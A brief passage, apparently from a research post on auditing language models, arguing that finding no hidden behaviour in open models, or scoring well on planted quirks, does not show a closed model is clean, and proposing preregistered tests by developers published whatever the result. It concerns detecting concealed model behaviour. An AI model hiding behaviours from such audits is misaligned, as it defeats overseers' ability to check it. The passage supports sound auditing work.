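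If a method finds no hidden behaviour in open models, that is not evidence that a closed model has none. A good score on planted quirks also doesn't show that the method would find a behaviour nobody planted. While the claim remains untested in the closed model, outsiders can ask the developer to run the test, with the prediction and controls written down beforehand, and to publish the result whatever it is.
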